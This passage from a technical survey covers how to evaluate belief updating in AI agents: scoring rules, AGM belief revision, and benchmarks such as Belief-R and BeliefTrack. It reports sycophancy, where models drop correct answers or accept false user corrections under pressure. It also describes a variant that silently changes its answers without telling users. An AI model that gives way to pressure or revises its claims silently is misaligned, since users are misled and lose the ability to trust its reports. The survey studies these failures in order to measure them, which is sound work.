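These agents all give a probability of 0.50 for a single flip, so scoring that prediction can't separate them. The evaluator can instead ask for the probabilities of all four results of two flips and apply a proper score to this joint prediction. If all biases are equally common among the coins, the agent that assigns 1/3 to two heads has an expected logarithmic score of 1.330, against 1.386 for the agent that assigns 1/4 (lower is better). If all the coins are fair, the expected scores are 1.445 for the agent that assigns 1/3 and 1.386 for the agent that assigns 1/4.

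An agent's joint prediction for several coin flips contains its planned update. Dividing its probability of two heads by its probability of heads on the first flip gives its confidence in heads after seeing one head. The differences in score are small for two flips, so the evaluator needs many coins or longer sequences. For ten heads in a row, an agent certain that the coin is fair assigns a probability of 1/1,024, while an agent that initially considers every bias equally likely assigns 1/11.

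The answers to the two questions must depend on the same unknown cause, as two future readings of the same box do. Asking about the balls in two unrelated boxes would reveal nothing. An ideal reasoner gives two "red" readings a probability of 0.34. An agent that says 0.25 has treated the readings as unrelated, and if it acts on that belief, it will learn nothing from the first reading.

### Evidence weight in language models

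Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much evidence a model's belief is worth by seeing how far new evidence moves it. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, information about a coin, added 16 new flips, and fitted a line to the resulting predictions. If a is the effect of the old share of heads and S is the effect of the new share, the belief's weight is

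w = 16 × a / S

For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 flips, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. Because w is a ratio, a model that pulls all its answers towards 50% by the same proportion still gives the correct w.

The models received the 64 flips either as a full list or as counts of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so both should have a weight of 64.

| Form of the evidence | Weight across the models |
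|---|---|
| Full list | 20 to 53 |
| Summary of counts | 9 to 151 |
| Either form, after the model writes out the counts | 58 to 67 |

The largest models came no closer than the smallest to giving a summary of 64 flips the weight of 64 flips. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary the weight of a few dozen flips whether it reported 8 or 64, so their beliefs hardly reflected the amount of evidence. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. After Li and colleagues told a model the coin's rate of heads, no new evidence changed its answer to one wording of the question, while under another wording the stated rate had the weight of 54 flips.

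Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and reconstruct the weight of that evidence from the text each time. The improvement when the counts were written out supports this, though the models also followed a written count when it was wrong. Li and colleagues cite similar findings about people, whose confidence depends more on how one-sided the evidence is than on how much of it there is.

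Agents that replace their history with a summary to save space are especially prone to this problem. The summary may preserve the agent's current answer but make the agent too slow or too quick to change it. An evaluator can test for this by giving the same new observations to two copies of the agent, one with the full record and one with the summary.

### Scientific evidence

Unlike the sensor, scientific findings don't have known error rates. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 hypotheses from published data, such as a claim that a drug makes a gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 related results, one at a time, and after each gives the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. The hidden experiments support half of the hypotheses.

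Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 obtained by always assigning 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

Igoe and colleagues had no exact posterior, so they used outcomes to judge the size of updates. After a model's estimate rises by 6 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis is supported should be four times as high as after an update near zero from a similar starting point. They summarise the comparison in a slope, β, which is 1 when updates are the right size on average and below 1 when they are too large. For an agent that exaggerates every update by the same factor, β is one divided by the update ratio, so the boxes agent that jumps to 0.95 would have a β of 0.47.

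Every model had a β below 1. The open model Qwen3, answering without reasoning, had a β of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0, a version trained with a Brier reward, reached 0.89. A model can forecast well and still make updates of the wrong size. Another version, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it, had the best Brier score of all (0.177) but a β of only 0.41.

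A model can have a low β because it overreacts to uninformative evidence, even if it weighs good evidence correctly. Suppose an agent responds perfectly to a working sensor but reacts just as strongly to a broken one that gives random readings. If it sees both equally often, its β will be about 0.45. Igoe and colleagues found some evidence that models misplace their attention in this way. On the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries across all genes than to specific results that experts considered more relevant.

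### Order and combination

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether models treat the same evidence consistently. In the order test, they placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of otherwise neutral results. The order effect is the model's belief when the strong result comes first minus its average belief when that result comes later. In the combination test, they showed the model a supporting result, an equal and opposite result, and then both together. The combination error is the gap between the update from both results together and the sum of the two separate updates. All figures are in decibans.

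| Model | Order effect | Combination error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, direct probability | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The order effects are small. The largest, 1.01 decibans, would move a belief of 0.50 to 0.56, while the largest combination error would move it to 0.85. Reasoning lowered the order effect by about half a deciban both before and after training, in one case turning a slight bias toward early evidence into a slight bias toward late evidence.

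A model that ignored all evidence would score zero on both tests, so they are useful only alongside a measure such as β. The combination test also assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If two measurements of the same thing disagree, a reader may reasonably doubt the method behind both, and then the two updates shouldn't simply add up. The order of the evidence can also legitimately matter, for instance when the world may have changed between observations.

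### Disputed likelihoods

All update ratios depend on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. These probabilities, called likelihoods, are often open to dispute. If an agent moves from 0.50 to 0.65 after a sensor supports a claim, it has under-reacted if the sensor is right 80% of the time, but updated by exactly the right amount if the sensor is right 65% of the time. An agent that seems to update too little may therefore just distrust the source.

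One solution is to fix the likelihoods by a rule that everyone can inspect. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, do this for teams of robots and sensors. Each report has a stated confidence, and each source has a reliability between 0 and 1:

accuracy = 0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability

A report with a confidence of 0.90 from a source with a reliability of 0.50 has an accuracy of 0.70. It provides 3.7 decibans of evidence, instead of the 9.5 it would provide if the source were fully reliable. The formula assumes that an unreliable source sometimes guesses at random, so it would be wrong for a source that lies or always errs in the same direction.

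Before testing any models, Bezerra and Yamazaki had an expert judge 35 cases without seeing the computed answers. The expert then compared the two sets of answers and accepted 29 of the computed ones. The six disagreements came from how the rule treated ties, so the researchers corrected it and regenerated the cases, and the expert accepted all 35. This is a good way to find mistakes in a rule, but one expert's approval doesn't show that others would choose the same likelihoods.

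The evaluator must also specify what an uncertain report means. Suppose a colleague says there is an 80% chance that the ball is red. The agent could adopt 0.80 as its new probability. Delgrande's *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* describes Jeffrey's rule this way. Hearing 80% again would then change nothing. Or the agent could treat the report as a reading from a source that is right 80% of the time. A second independent report would then raise its confidence to 0.94. Delgrande argues for the second approach with repeated sensor observations.

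Letting the agent estimate the likelihoods doesn't settle the dispute. Murphy found that forecasts were less accurate when a language model's likelihood estimates were used in an explicit Bayesian calculation than when the model updated its probability directly. An agent whose update doesn't match its own likelihood estimates is inconsistent, but its forecast may still be more accurate than the one those estimates imply.

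When experts disagree about the strength of the evidence but agree on limits, the evaluator can compute a range of acceptable updates. If they put the sensor's accuracy between 70% and 90%, a "red" reading provides between 3.7 and 9.5 decibans of evidence for red. An agent that starts at 0.50 should then move to somewhere between 0.70 and 0.90, so a move to 0.65 is an under-reaction by any of the experts' estimates, a move to 0.95 is an over-reaction, and a move to 0.75 is defensible. If the experts agree only that the reading favours red, the evaluator can still count updates in the wrong direction.

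An agent that is unsure of the sensor's accuracy should average over the possible accuracies. If 70% and 90% are equally likely, the first "red" reading adds 6.0 decibans, as before, but a second adds only 5.1, because both readings come from the same sensor, which may be the less accurate one. An evaluator who expected 6.0 each time would wrongly mark the second update as an under-reaction.

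## Retracting, keeping and defending beliefs

Many agents hold beliefs without attaching probabilities to them. For example, a robot's map may just list a parcel as being in the cupboard, and a chatbot may just answer "Vienna". An evaluator can't measure how much such an agent updates its beliefs, but can check which claims it adds, keeps and drops when new information arrives. If the information comes from a user, the evaluator also needs to know whether the agent responded to evidence or to pressure.

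### The AGM requirements

The standard theory of such changes comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and takes its name, AGM, from their initials. It treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. The agent can add a sentence, remove one, or revise, which means adding a sentence and removing whatever conflicts with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic requirements for revision. Three of them do most of the work:

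- **Success:** the agent believes the new information.
- **Consistency:** its beliefs don't contradict each other afterwards, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- **Vacuity:** if the new information conflicts with nothing, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.

The guiding idea is that an agent should give up no more of its beliefs than it has to. Suppose an agent believes that box 1 holds a red ball, that boxes 1 and 2 match, and that box 3 holds a blue ball. The first two beliefs imply that box 2 holds a red ball. The agent then opens box 2 and sees a blue ball.

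| What the agent still believes about the other boxes | Result |
|---|---|
| Box 1 is red, boxes 1 and 2 match, box 3 is blue | Contradiction |
| Box 1 is red, box 3 is blue | Acceptable |
| Boxes 1 and 2 match, box 3 is blue | Acceptable, and box 1 must now be blue |
| Nothing | Consistent, but far too much lost |

In AGM, the choice between the two acceptable results depends on a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. If the agent got the colour of box 1 from a noisy sensor and learned of the match from a reliable source, it should keep its belief in the match. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the theory offers little guidance on where such a ranking comes from.

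The six requirements are also weaker than the guiding idea. An agent that forgets everything except the new fact whenever it meets a conflict satisfies all six, because the rule against giving anything up applies only when there is no conflict. An evaluator therefore needs a separate measure to find out whether an agent keeps its unrelated beliefs.

The most disputed requirement is Success. Suppose the agent has looked into box 3 and seen a blue ball, and then the noisy sensor reads "red". If Success requires the agent to believe that the ball is red, it has to abandon what it saw. A defender of AGM can answer that the new information is only "the sensor read red", which the agent can accept without changing its mind about the ball. This describes the case correctly, but the theory then no longer specifies when a report is reliable enough to believe. Other theories let the agent reject some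 new information.

AGM also assumes that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does. The philosopher Isaac Levi interprets the belief set as what the agent is committed to believing. Even on that reading, exact revision takes so much computation in the worst case that large systems have to approximate it.

### Retraction, preservation and recovery

An evaluator can turn these ideas into two rates. In both, "unsupported" means that the remaining evidence no longer justifies the claim.

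retraction rate = newly unsupported claims that the agent drops / newly unsupported claims

preservation rate = still supported claims that the agent keeps / still supported claims

Suppose an agent holds 20 claims about the colours of balls, eight from sensor A and 12 from sensor B, and then learns that sensor A was broken. If it drops six of the eight claims from sensor A, its retraction rate is 75%. If it also drops three of the 12 from sensor B, its preservation rate is 75%. An agent that keeps every claim has a retraction rate of 0% and a preservation rate of 100%, while one that clears its memory has a retraction rate of 100% and a preservation rate of 0%. If two readings from sensor B had also supported one of the eight claims from sensor A, the agent should keep that claim, so the evaluator has to know all the support for each claim.

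*AGM-Bench* tested seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems based on AGM. The models usually accepted new information and stayed consistent, but they often dropped beliefs that the information didn't affect. After several revisions in a row, they also kept claims they should have retracted. Models with extra training in reasoning, such as o3-mini, were better at a single revision, but their performance fell faster over a series of revisions.

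Speed of recovery should be measured against the posterior, because an agent can change its answer too early as well as too late. Suppose an agent says "red" after two "red" readings, but the ball is blue and all later readings are "blue". The posterior for red falls to 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.06 over the next four readings. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent should switch to "unknown" after the first "blue" reading and to "blue" after the fourth. An agent that says "blue" after six "blue" readings is two readings late, while one that says it after a single reading is three early, even though it gets the right answer sooner. Some agents never recover, and an average that excludes them makes recovery look faster than it is, so the evaluator should also report the share that recover by a fixed deadline.

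Checking only the final belief can hide slow recovery. In the benchmark for teams of robots and sensors described earlier, Bezerra and Yamazaki scored beliefs after every report. In three of the formats they used, the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell to 20–25% after the third report, which was often the one that tested the belief, and rose back to 62–81% after the fourth. They also scored simple rules separately on keeping correct beliefs and on revising beliefs when justified. A majority vote among the reports kept the correct belief in only 33% of cases where weak evidence opposed it, and revised correctly in 66% of cases that called for revision. Weighting each report by its source's reliability raised these figures to 100% and 86%, as expected, because the correct answers depended on reliability.

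### Belief-R

Belief-R, an early test for language models, examines the same two abilities. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) adapted it from a 1989 psychology experiment. A model first reads two premises: "If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to finish." It should conclude that she will study late in the library. It then reads a third premise and chooses between "she will", "she will not" and "she may or may not".

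If the third premise is "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", the expected answer changes to "she may or may not", because the library might be closed. The first conclusion still holds if the third premise is instead "if she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library". Belief-R has 1,074 questions where the conclusion should change and 670 where it should stay the same, and its main score is the average of the two accuracies.

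Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models. Most of the smaller ones almost never revised their conclusion, and the best of the larger ones, including GPT-4 Turbo, averaged about 50%. Models that were good at updating were generally poor at keeping a conclusion, and asking them to reason step by step made little difference. An average of 50% is no better than a model would get by never changing its conclusion or by always answering "she may or may not", since each strategy scores 100% on one kind of question and 0% on the other.

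However, the expected answers are open to challenge. Models are asked what must follow if the premises are true, and in strict logic she will still study late in the library, even with the third premise added. The expected answer depends on inferring, as most people do, that she can study there only if the library is open. Wilie and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least four of five people agreed, about 65% of the original set. Belief-R therefore measures agreement with people's ordinary reading of the premises, and some of the models' failures to update may be correct in strict logic.

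### BeliefTrack

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with BeliefTrack. The model gets a fixed list of possible rules about number triples, or of possible faults in an electrical circuit. After each piece of evidence, it must list exactly the possibilities that remain. A program can determine the correct answers, so they don't depend on how people interpret a sentence.

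Suppose the candidates are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10". The model is told that (4, 5, 6) fits the rule, which both candidates allow, and that (3, 8, 1) doesn't. The second fact rules out "the sum is greater than 10", since 3 + 8 + 1 = 12. The model is then told that the second fact was wrong and (3, 8, 1) does fit. It now has to rule out "the numbers ascend" and bring back "the sum is greater than 10".

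BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure. In a failed stay, the model answers wrongly after new evidence that should not change its answer. In a failed update, it answers wrongly after a correction. In a failed isolation, it answers wrongly when the conversation includes irrelevant remarks but correctly without them. The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| Training | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
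|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 60% | 84% | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| None, with instructions for tracking beliefs | 49% | 69% | 81% | 47% | 63% | 81% |
| Rewarded on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Rewarded on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

Instructions hardly helped, but training with a reward for listing the right possibilities did, even on the task not used in training. The training also reduced failed isolation, although it included no irrelevant remarks. This result comes from only 43 cases per task.

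The scoring makes all the rates look high, because Xu and colleagues run each case three times and count it as a failure if any run fails. If the runs were independent, a rate of 60% would mean that about 26% of single runs failed. But larger models also made mistakes. On 135 rule problems with irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 20% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### True and false corrections

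Every correction in BeliefTrack is true, but real users may also give false ones. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it adopts a user's view because the user holds it. A test for sycophancy usually has the user dispute a right answer and counts how often the model abandons it, so a model that never revises its answers gets a perfect score.

The remedy is a paired test in which the user offers a true correction when the agent is wrong and a false one when it is right. The evaluator then compares how often the agent accepts each kind. Suppose three agents each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, and the user then disputes every answer.

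| Agent | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Difference | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0 points | 80 |
| Agrees with everyone | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 points | 20 |
| Selective | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80 points | 90 |

A test with only false corrections would rank the stubborn agent first, and one with only true corrections would favour the agent that agrees with everyone. The difference between each agent's acceptance rates for true and false corrections shows that neither agent distinguishes the two.

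The number of right answers afterwards is a poorer measure, because it depends on how many were right before. An agent that accepts 60% of true corrections and 20% of false ones has some ability to tell them apart. Starting from 80 right answers, it would still gain only 12 and lose 16. Starting from 50, it would gain 30 and lose 10. With a as the initial accuracy, challenging every answer helps only if

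(1 − a) × share of true corrections accepted > a × share of false corrections accepted

The true and false corrections should also match in tone, length and apparent expertise, or the agent may respond to those differences instead of to the content. If neither correction comes with a reason, the agent can use only its own doubts to tell them apart. It should then change its answer more often where it was less sure, which is the standard that *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models switched more often when their original answer was wrong, though many switches still abandoned a right one. To test whether an agent can also judge reasons, the evaluator has to supply both good and bad ones.

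A test that demands a one-word reply may make a model look more sycophantic than it is in normal use. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had no room to finish their reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction rose and fell together, as if both came from a general readiness to change the answer. When the models could reason fully, the two no longer moved together, and self-correction was the larger effect.

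### Evidence under user pressure

Giving a model the relevant evidence doesn't reliably stop it from yielding to user pressure. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on 770 claims from official US climate reports, whose authors had labelled their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to name the label. In some conditions the user insisted on a wrong label by giving a personal opinion, posing a sceptical challenge or citing other researchers. The table shows the accuracy of three models when the user cited other researchers.

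| Text that the model saw | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4% | 28% | 27% |
| Claim and evidence | 38% | 24% | 17% |
| The above and research gaps | 36% | 19% | 12% |
| The above and the authors' account of their confidence | 59% | 50% | 47% |

Without pressure, Mistral-7B was 53% accurate when given only the claim. Adding evidence made it less likely to give in to pressure but made the other two models more likely to, especially when the text also described gaps in the research. All three did much better when given the authors' account of their own confidence. That account usually contains the label in words, so the last row mainly shows whether a model will repeat an answer it has been given.

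Because the user is always wrong, the study can't separate good judgement from stubbornness. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% from the claim alone, with or without the appeal to other researchers. A model that always answered "high" would score 53.9%, the share of claims with that label, so Gemma's unchanged score isn't good evidence that it resisted the appeal. The user's messages also end with an instruction to rate the claim "accordingly", which some models may have obeyed without changing their assessment of the evidence.

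More recent models still give in sometimes. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student shows a model a correct solution to an engineering problem about forces and insists that the solution is wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, the leading companies' models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time, with rates from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This restriction matters because a model that can't solve a problem may reject a correct solution out of ignorance.

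### Clinging and giving way

A model can be too reluctant to change its answer and also give too much weight to criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They could measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first judgement, which is impossible with people. Having chosen an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. They also gave far more weight to advice that opposed their answer than to advice that supported it. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer combines these two effects, which may partly cancel. An evaluator can separate them by hiding the model's first answer in some trials and varying whether the advice agrees with it.

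Models can grow more confident in their side of a debate even as an opponent argues against it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models and asked both sides after each speech how likely they were to win. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. It should have stayed at 50%, because only one side can win, even if that side has good reason to become more confident. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. But the researchers had assigned the sides, so the models' confidence in winning may not reflect how firmly they would hold their own beliefs.

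### BeliefShift's evidence sensitivity

*BeliefShift* follows simulated users through 10 to 50 conversations and asks a model to estimate the user's opinions after each. Some conversations contain new evidence, and others contain only talk that might nudge the user. The Evidence Sensitivity Index (ESI) is

ESI = share of evidence conversations with an update − share of no-evidence conversations with an update

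where an update is any change in the model's estimate above a fixed size. Like the difference in the paired test, it gives zero both to a model that never updates and to one that always does. With access to earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama 3 model 0.19.

The index ignores the direction of updates, so a model that updated in the wrong direction after every piece of evidence could score 1. It also assesses the model's picture of the user rather than the model's own beliefs. If a user adopts a false opinion for no good reason, an accurate model should record the change, but doing so would worsen its score.

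The benchmark's main conclusion, that models good at following real changes are bad at resisting drift, is doubtful. Across the seven models with access to earlier conversations, the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5, and GPT-4o is the main exception. The formula for the drift score is also faulty. It compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's. If the user's opinion hasn't changed, as the test intends, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does.

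### Hard cases

A speaker who gives no reasons can still provide evidence. Suppose an agent has two "red" readings for a box, so its odds on red are 16 to 1. Then a user who checked separately says the ball is blue. The right response depends on how often the user is correct.

| User's reliability | Posterior for red | Response at a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | "Red" |
| 80% | 0.80 | "Unknown" |
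| 90% | 0.64 | "Unknown" |
| 99% | 0.14 | "Unknown" |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | "Blue" |

Over most of this range, the agent should neither defend its answer nor adopt the user's. A test that records only whether the agent gave in would incorrectly score an agent that does neither, so the evaluator should state the speaker's reliability and accept "unknown" as a response. Models may also give a bare statement too much weight, as some did when Li and colleagues gave them summaries of coin flips.

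An agent can also become too confident by counting a repeated claim as new evidence. If a user who is right 80% of the time makes the same claim three times, an agent with no other evidence that counts it three times will be 98% sure instead of 80%. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found this fault in a memory system that treats all statements as equally reliable, where repeated claims gain weight however untrustworthy they are. When the system also estimated the reliability of each statement, it was right in every test where false statements interrupted a stable fact, while a language model that searched the stored statements was right in 75% of those tests. The statements differed in how confidently they were worded, so such a system might still accept a lie that is stated confidently. An evaluator can test for the fault by having the user repeat a claim with no new information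 and checking that the agent's answer stays the same.

When evidence turns out to be forged, the agent must undo an update that was reasonable at the time. If one of two "red" readings is found to be a forgery, the posterior should fall from 0.94 to 0.80, and the agent should return to "unknown". It should switch to "blue" only if the forgery itself suggests that someone wanted to hide a blue ball. The agent must also withdraw anything it inferred from the forged reading, so it needs a record of which beliefs depended on which evidence. *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026) describes a robot that removes a bad observation by recalculating its belief without that observation or any later evidence that depended on it. To save space, the robot eventually merges old observations into one figure, after which it can no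 longer remove them individually.

Such cases are also a problem for an AGM requirement called Recovery, under which an agent that drops a belief and then regains it should get back everything it lost. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later says that she had a child, Recovery would bring back both the son and the daughter, although the only support for either was the novel. A preservation test that followed Recovery here would penalise the agent for sensibly not restoring both beliefs.

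In *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, Alqithami (2026) proposes that groups of AI agents should change a shared answer only when they have verified evidence, but notes that a document with a valid signature can still be false. In a test on 200 scientific claims, the rule allowed 20 changes that corrected an answer and 12 that made a correct answer wrong. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.0%, a gain that could be due to chance. A model simply given the retrieved passages reached 61.5%.

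## Using the measures together

A poor agent can score well on any one of the measures described so far, so evaluators need to use several together. The simplest way to see which combinations work is to score the same agents on every measure.

### Five agents and 100 boxes

Suppose the sensor reads 60 boxes twice, with the same result both times, and cannot read another 40. A visitor then names a colour for every box. The agents know that the visitor is guessing, so these remarks provide no evidence, and the posteriors stay at 0.94 for the readable boxes and 0.50 for the others. Five agents then report on every box:

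- One follows the evidence. It names the colour with a confidence of 0.94 where it has readings and says "unknown" elsewhere.
- One always says "unknown".
- One always says "red, 0.50".
- One guesses a colour before the first reading, states a confidence of 0.99 and never changes its mind.
- One believes whatever the sensor or the visitor told it last, with a confidence of 0.99. It changes its answers without saying so.

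The evaluator has to decide in advance how to score abstentions. Here, a bare "unknown" doesn't count towards calibration error, because it contains no probability, but it counts as 0.50 in the Brier score. For accuracy on known and unknown states, the evaluator treats any answer with confidence below 0.90 as "unknown". Without this rule, the agent that always says "red, 0.50" would score 50% on known states and 0% on unknown ones, instead of 0% and 100%.

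| Measure | Follows evidence | Always "unknown" | Always 0.50 | First guess | Last told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Unsupported certainty, share of boxes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on known states | 94% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on unknown states | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
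| Contradictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Update ratio for the two readings | 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

These are long-run averages. For the agent that follows the evidence, the expected squared error is 0.055 for a readable box and 0.25 for an unreadable one, so

Brier score = (60 × 0.055 + 40 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.133

The first-guess and last-told agents are right about half of the boxes, which gives

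calibration error = |0.50 − 0.99| = 0.49

Brier score = 0.50 × 0.01² + 0.50 × 0.99² = 0.49

Both agents are certain about all 40 unreadable boxes, and in 30 of the readable boxes they are certain of a colour that the readings oppose, so each has 70 cases of unsupported certainty. In the other 30 readable boxes their answer happens to match the readings, so it counts as supported. The last-told agent's 30 contradictions are the boxes where it silently dropped the sensor's readings. Its confidence of 0.99 is 20 decibans, while two agreeing readings warrant 12, so its update ratio is 1.7.

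The agent that always says "unknown" passes the measures of unsupported certainty, unknown states and contradictions. Calibration error and the update ratio don't apply to it because it never states a probability. The agent that always says 0.50 passes the same three measures and is also perfectly calibrated. The first-guess agent passes only the contradiction count. The last-told agent would also pass that count if the evaluator counted only contradictions between claims held at the same time, because it never holds two claims about one box at once.

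The first-guess and last-told agents have identical scores for their final answers, although one ignores all information and the other believes everything. Only measures that track their answers over time can distinguish them. The visitor's remarks should not have moved any agent, but they moved the last-told agent by 20 decibans on average.

Accuracy on known states and accuracy on unknown states, used together, are enough to reject all four poor agents. They would not reject an agent that claims 0.99 for the readable boxes and says "unknown" for the rest. That agent differs from the one that follows the evidence only in calibration error (0.05), update ratio (1.7) and, slightly, Brier score (0.135 against 0.133).

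### Cochinescu's belief store

Sebastian Cochinescu applied most of these measures to one real system in *Truth for Believable AI*, published in September 2026. The system is a layer of rules around an unmodified copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. The layer stores each claim with a confidence level and a source, which can be the model's own memory, a small collection of documents, an inference or the user. It uses the confidence and source to decide whether to assert the claim, hedge it mildly or strongly, or decline to answer.

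The test covered the capitals of 60 countries, of which the model knew 45, and the countries' continents, which the system inferred from the capitals. In 120 simulated conversations of 24 turns each, a user asked questions, repeated some of them, and made statements and corrections, about half of which were false. Cochinescu compared the full system with six variants, including one that asserted everything and one that had no store. The full system passed three of the seven checks whose pass marks were set before this test.

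The most surprising failure was on calibration error, which Cochinescu calculated by assigning a confidence of 0.9 to an assertion, 0.6 to a mild hedge and 0.3 to a strong one. The variant that asserted everything had an error of only 0.0025 to 0.035, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for the full system. Its constant confidence of 0.9 happened to be very close to its accuracy of about 91%, which made it a real example of an agent that always states its overall success rate.

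The full system lost because it hedged claims that were almost always true. It gave 660 answers with a mild hedge, and 96.8% were right, 37 points above the assigned 0.6. Of these, 609 were inferences, which the rules never allowed it to assert. The measure correctly showed that the system was underconfident, although Cochinescu blames the measure for the result. The measure's flaw was giving an excellent score to a variant whose wording didn't help the user judge which answers to trust. In an earlier trial with a simulated model that was wrong more often, the same measure favoured the full system, by 0.161 to 0.237. The ranking thus depended on how often the underlying model was right.

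The full system did better on other measures. Its rate of confident false claims was 1.8%, against 8.7% for the variant that asserted everything, and its answers were slightly more accurate (92.4% against 90.6%), but it answered fewer questions (83.3% against 92.5%).

### Two confidence signals

After this result, Cochinescu added a check, the AUROC of the wording, which measures how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent with only one wording, such as one that asserts everything, scores exactly 0.50 and can't pass.

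The system could take its confidence from the average probability of the tokens in its answer or from how often eight repeated answers agreed with the original one. The AUROC was 0.66 with agreement and 0.41 with token probabilities, which means that the system tended to give higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones when it used token probabilities.

Token probabilities were only part of the problem. When the system chose its wording from token probabilities without considering the source of a claim, the AUROC was 0.57, slightly better than chance. The model often gave a high probability to a fluent wrong answer, such as a country's former capital, and the system asserted it. The rules about sources made the system hedge accurate inferences mildly. Each part seems reasonable, but together they made the system word wrong answers more confidently than accurate inferences.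 An evaluator who tested only the confidence signal would have missed this.

Cochinescu then tested the system with agreement as its only signal, and it passed the new check on both the original conversations and a new set. But Cochinescu chose that signal because of the earlier result, and the new conversations used the same 60 countries.

### Contradictions and corrections

The full system never contradicted itself without recording a revision, while the variant without a store did so on 2.9% of repeated questions, just short of the required three-point difference. The store had little to improve because Cochinescu had set the model to choose the most probable token every time, so it nearly always repeated its earlier answer. The remaining contradictions arose when the system answered from the model's memory once and from a document the next time. With this setting, a contradiction count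 measures how repeatable the software is and doesn't detect a false answer that the agent keeps repeating. To test whether a store helps, an evaluator should let the model's answers vary, as they do in most ordinary use.

The scoring rule also counted any change of answer that appeared in the system's log, even if the system had never mentioned the change. A variant that revised its beliefs silently therefore scored as well as one that reported its mistakes, although the difference matters to users.

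The results for corrections look good until we separate two kinds of case.

| Correction | True ones accepted | False ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The system held no belief on the matter | 93 of 93 | 62 of 62 |
| It contradicted a belief the system held | 12 of 27 (44%) | 19 of 131 (15%) |
| All | 105 of 120 (88%) | 81 of 193 (42%) |

The overall difference of 46 points between the acceptance rates for true and false corrections easily passed the check. However, the system accepted every correction about which it had no prior belief, so those cases show no ability to tell true from false. They made up most of the true corrections but only about a third of the false ones, which increased the overall difference. When the system already held a belief, the difference was 30 points, and the system rejected more than half of the true corrections.

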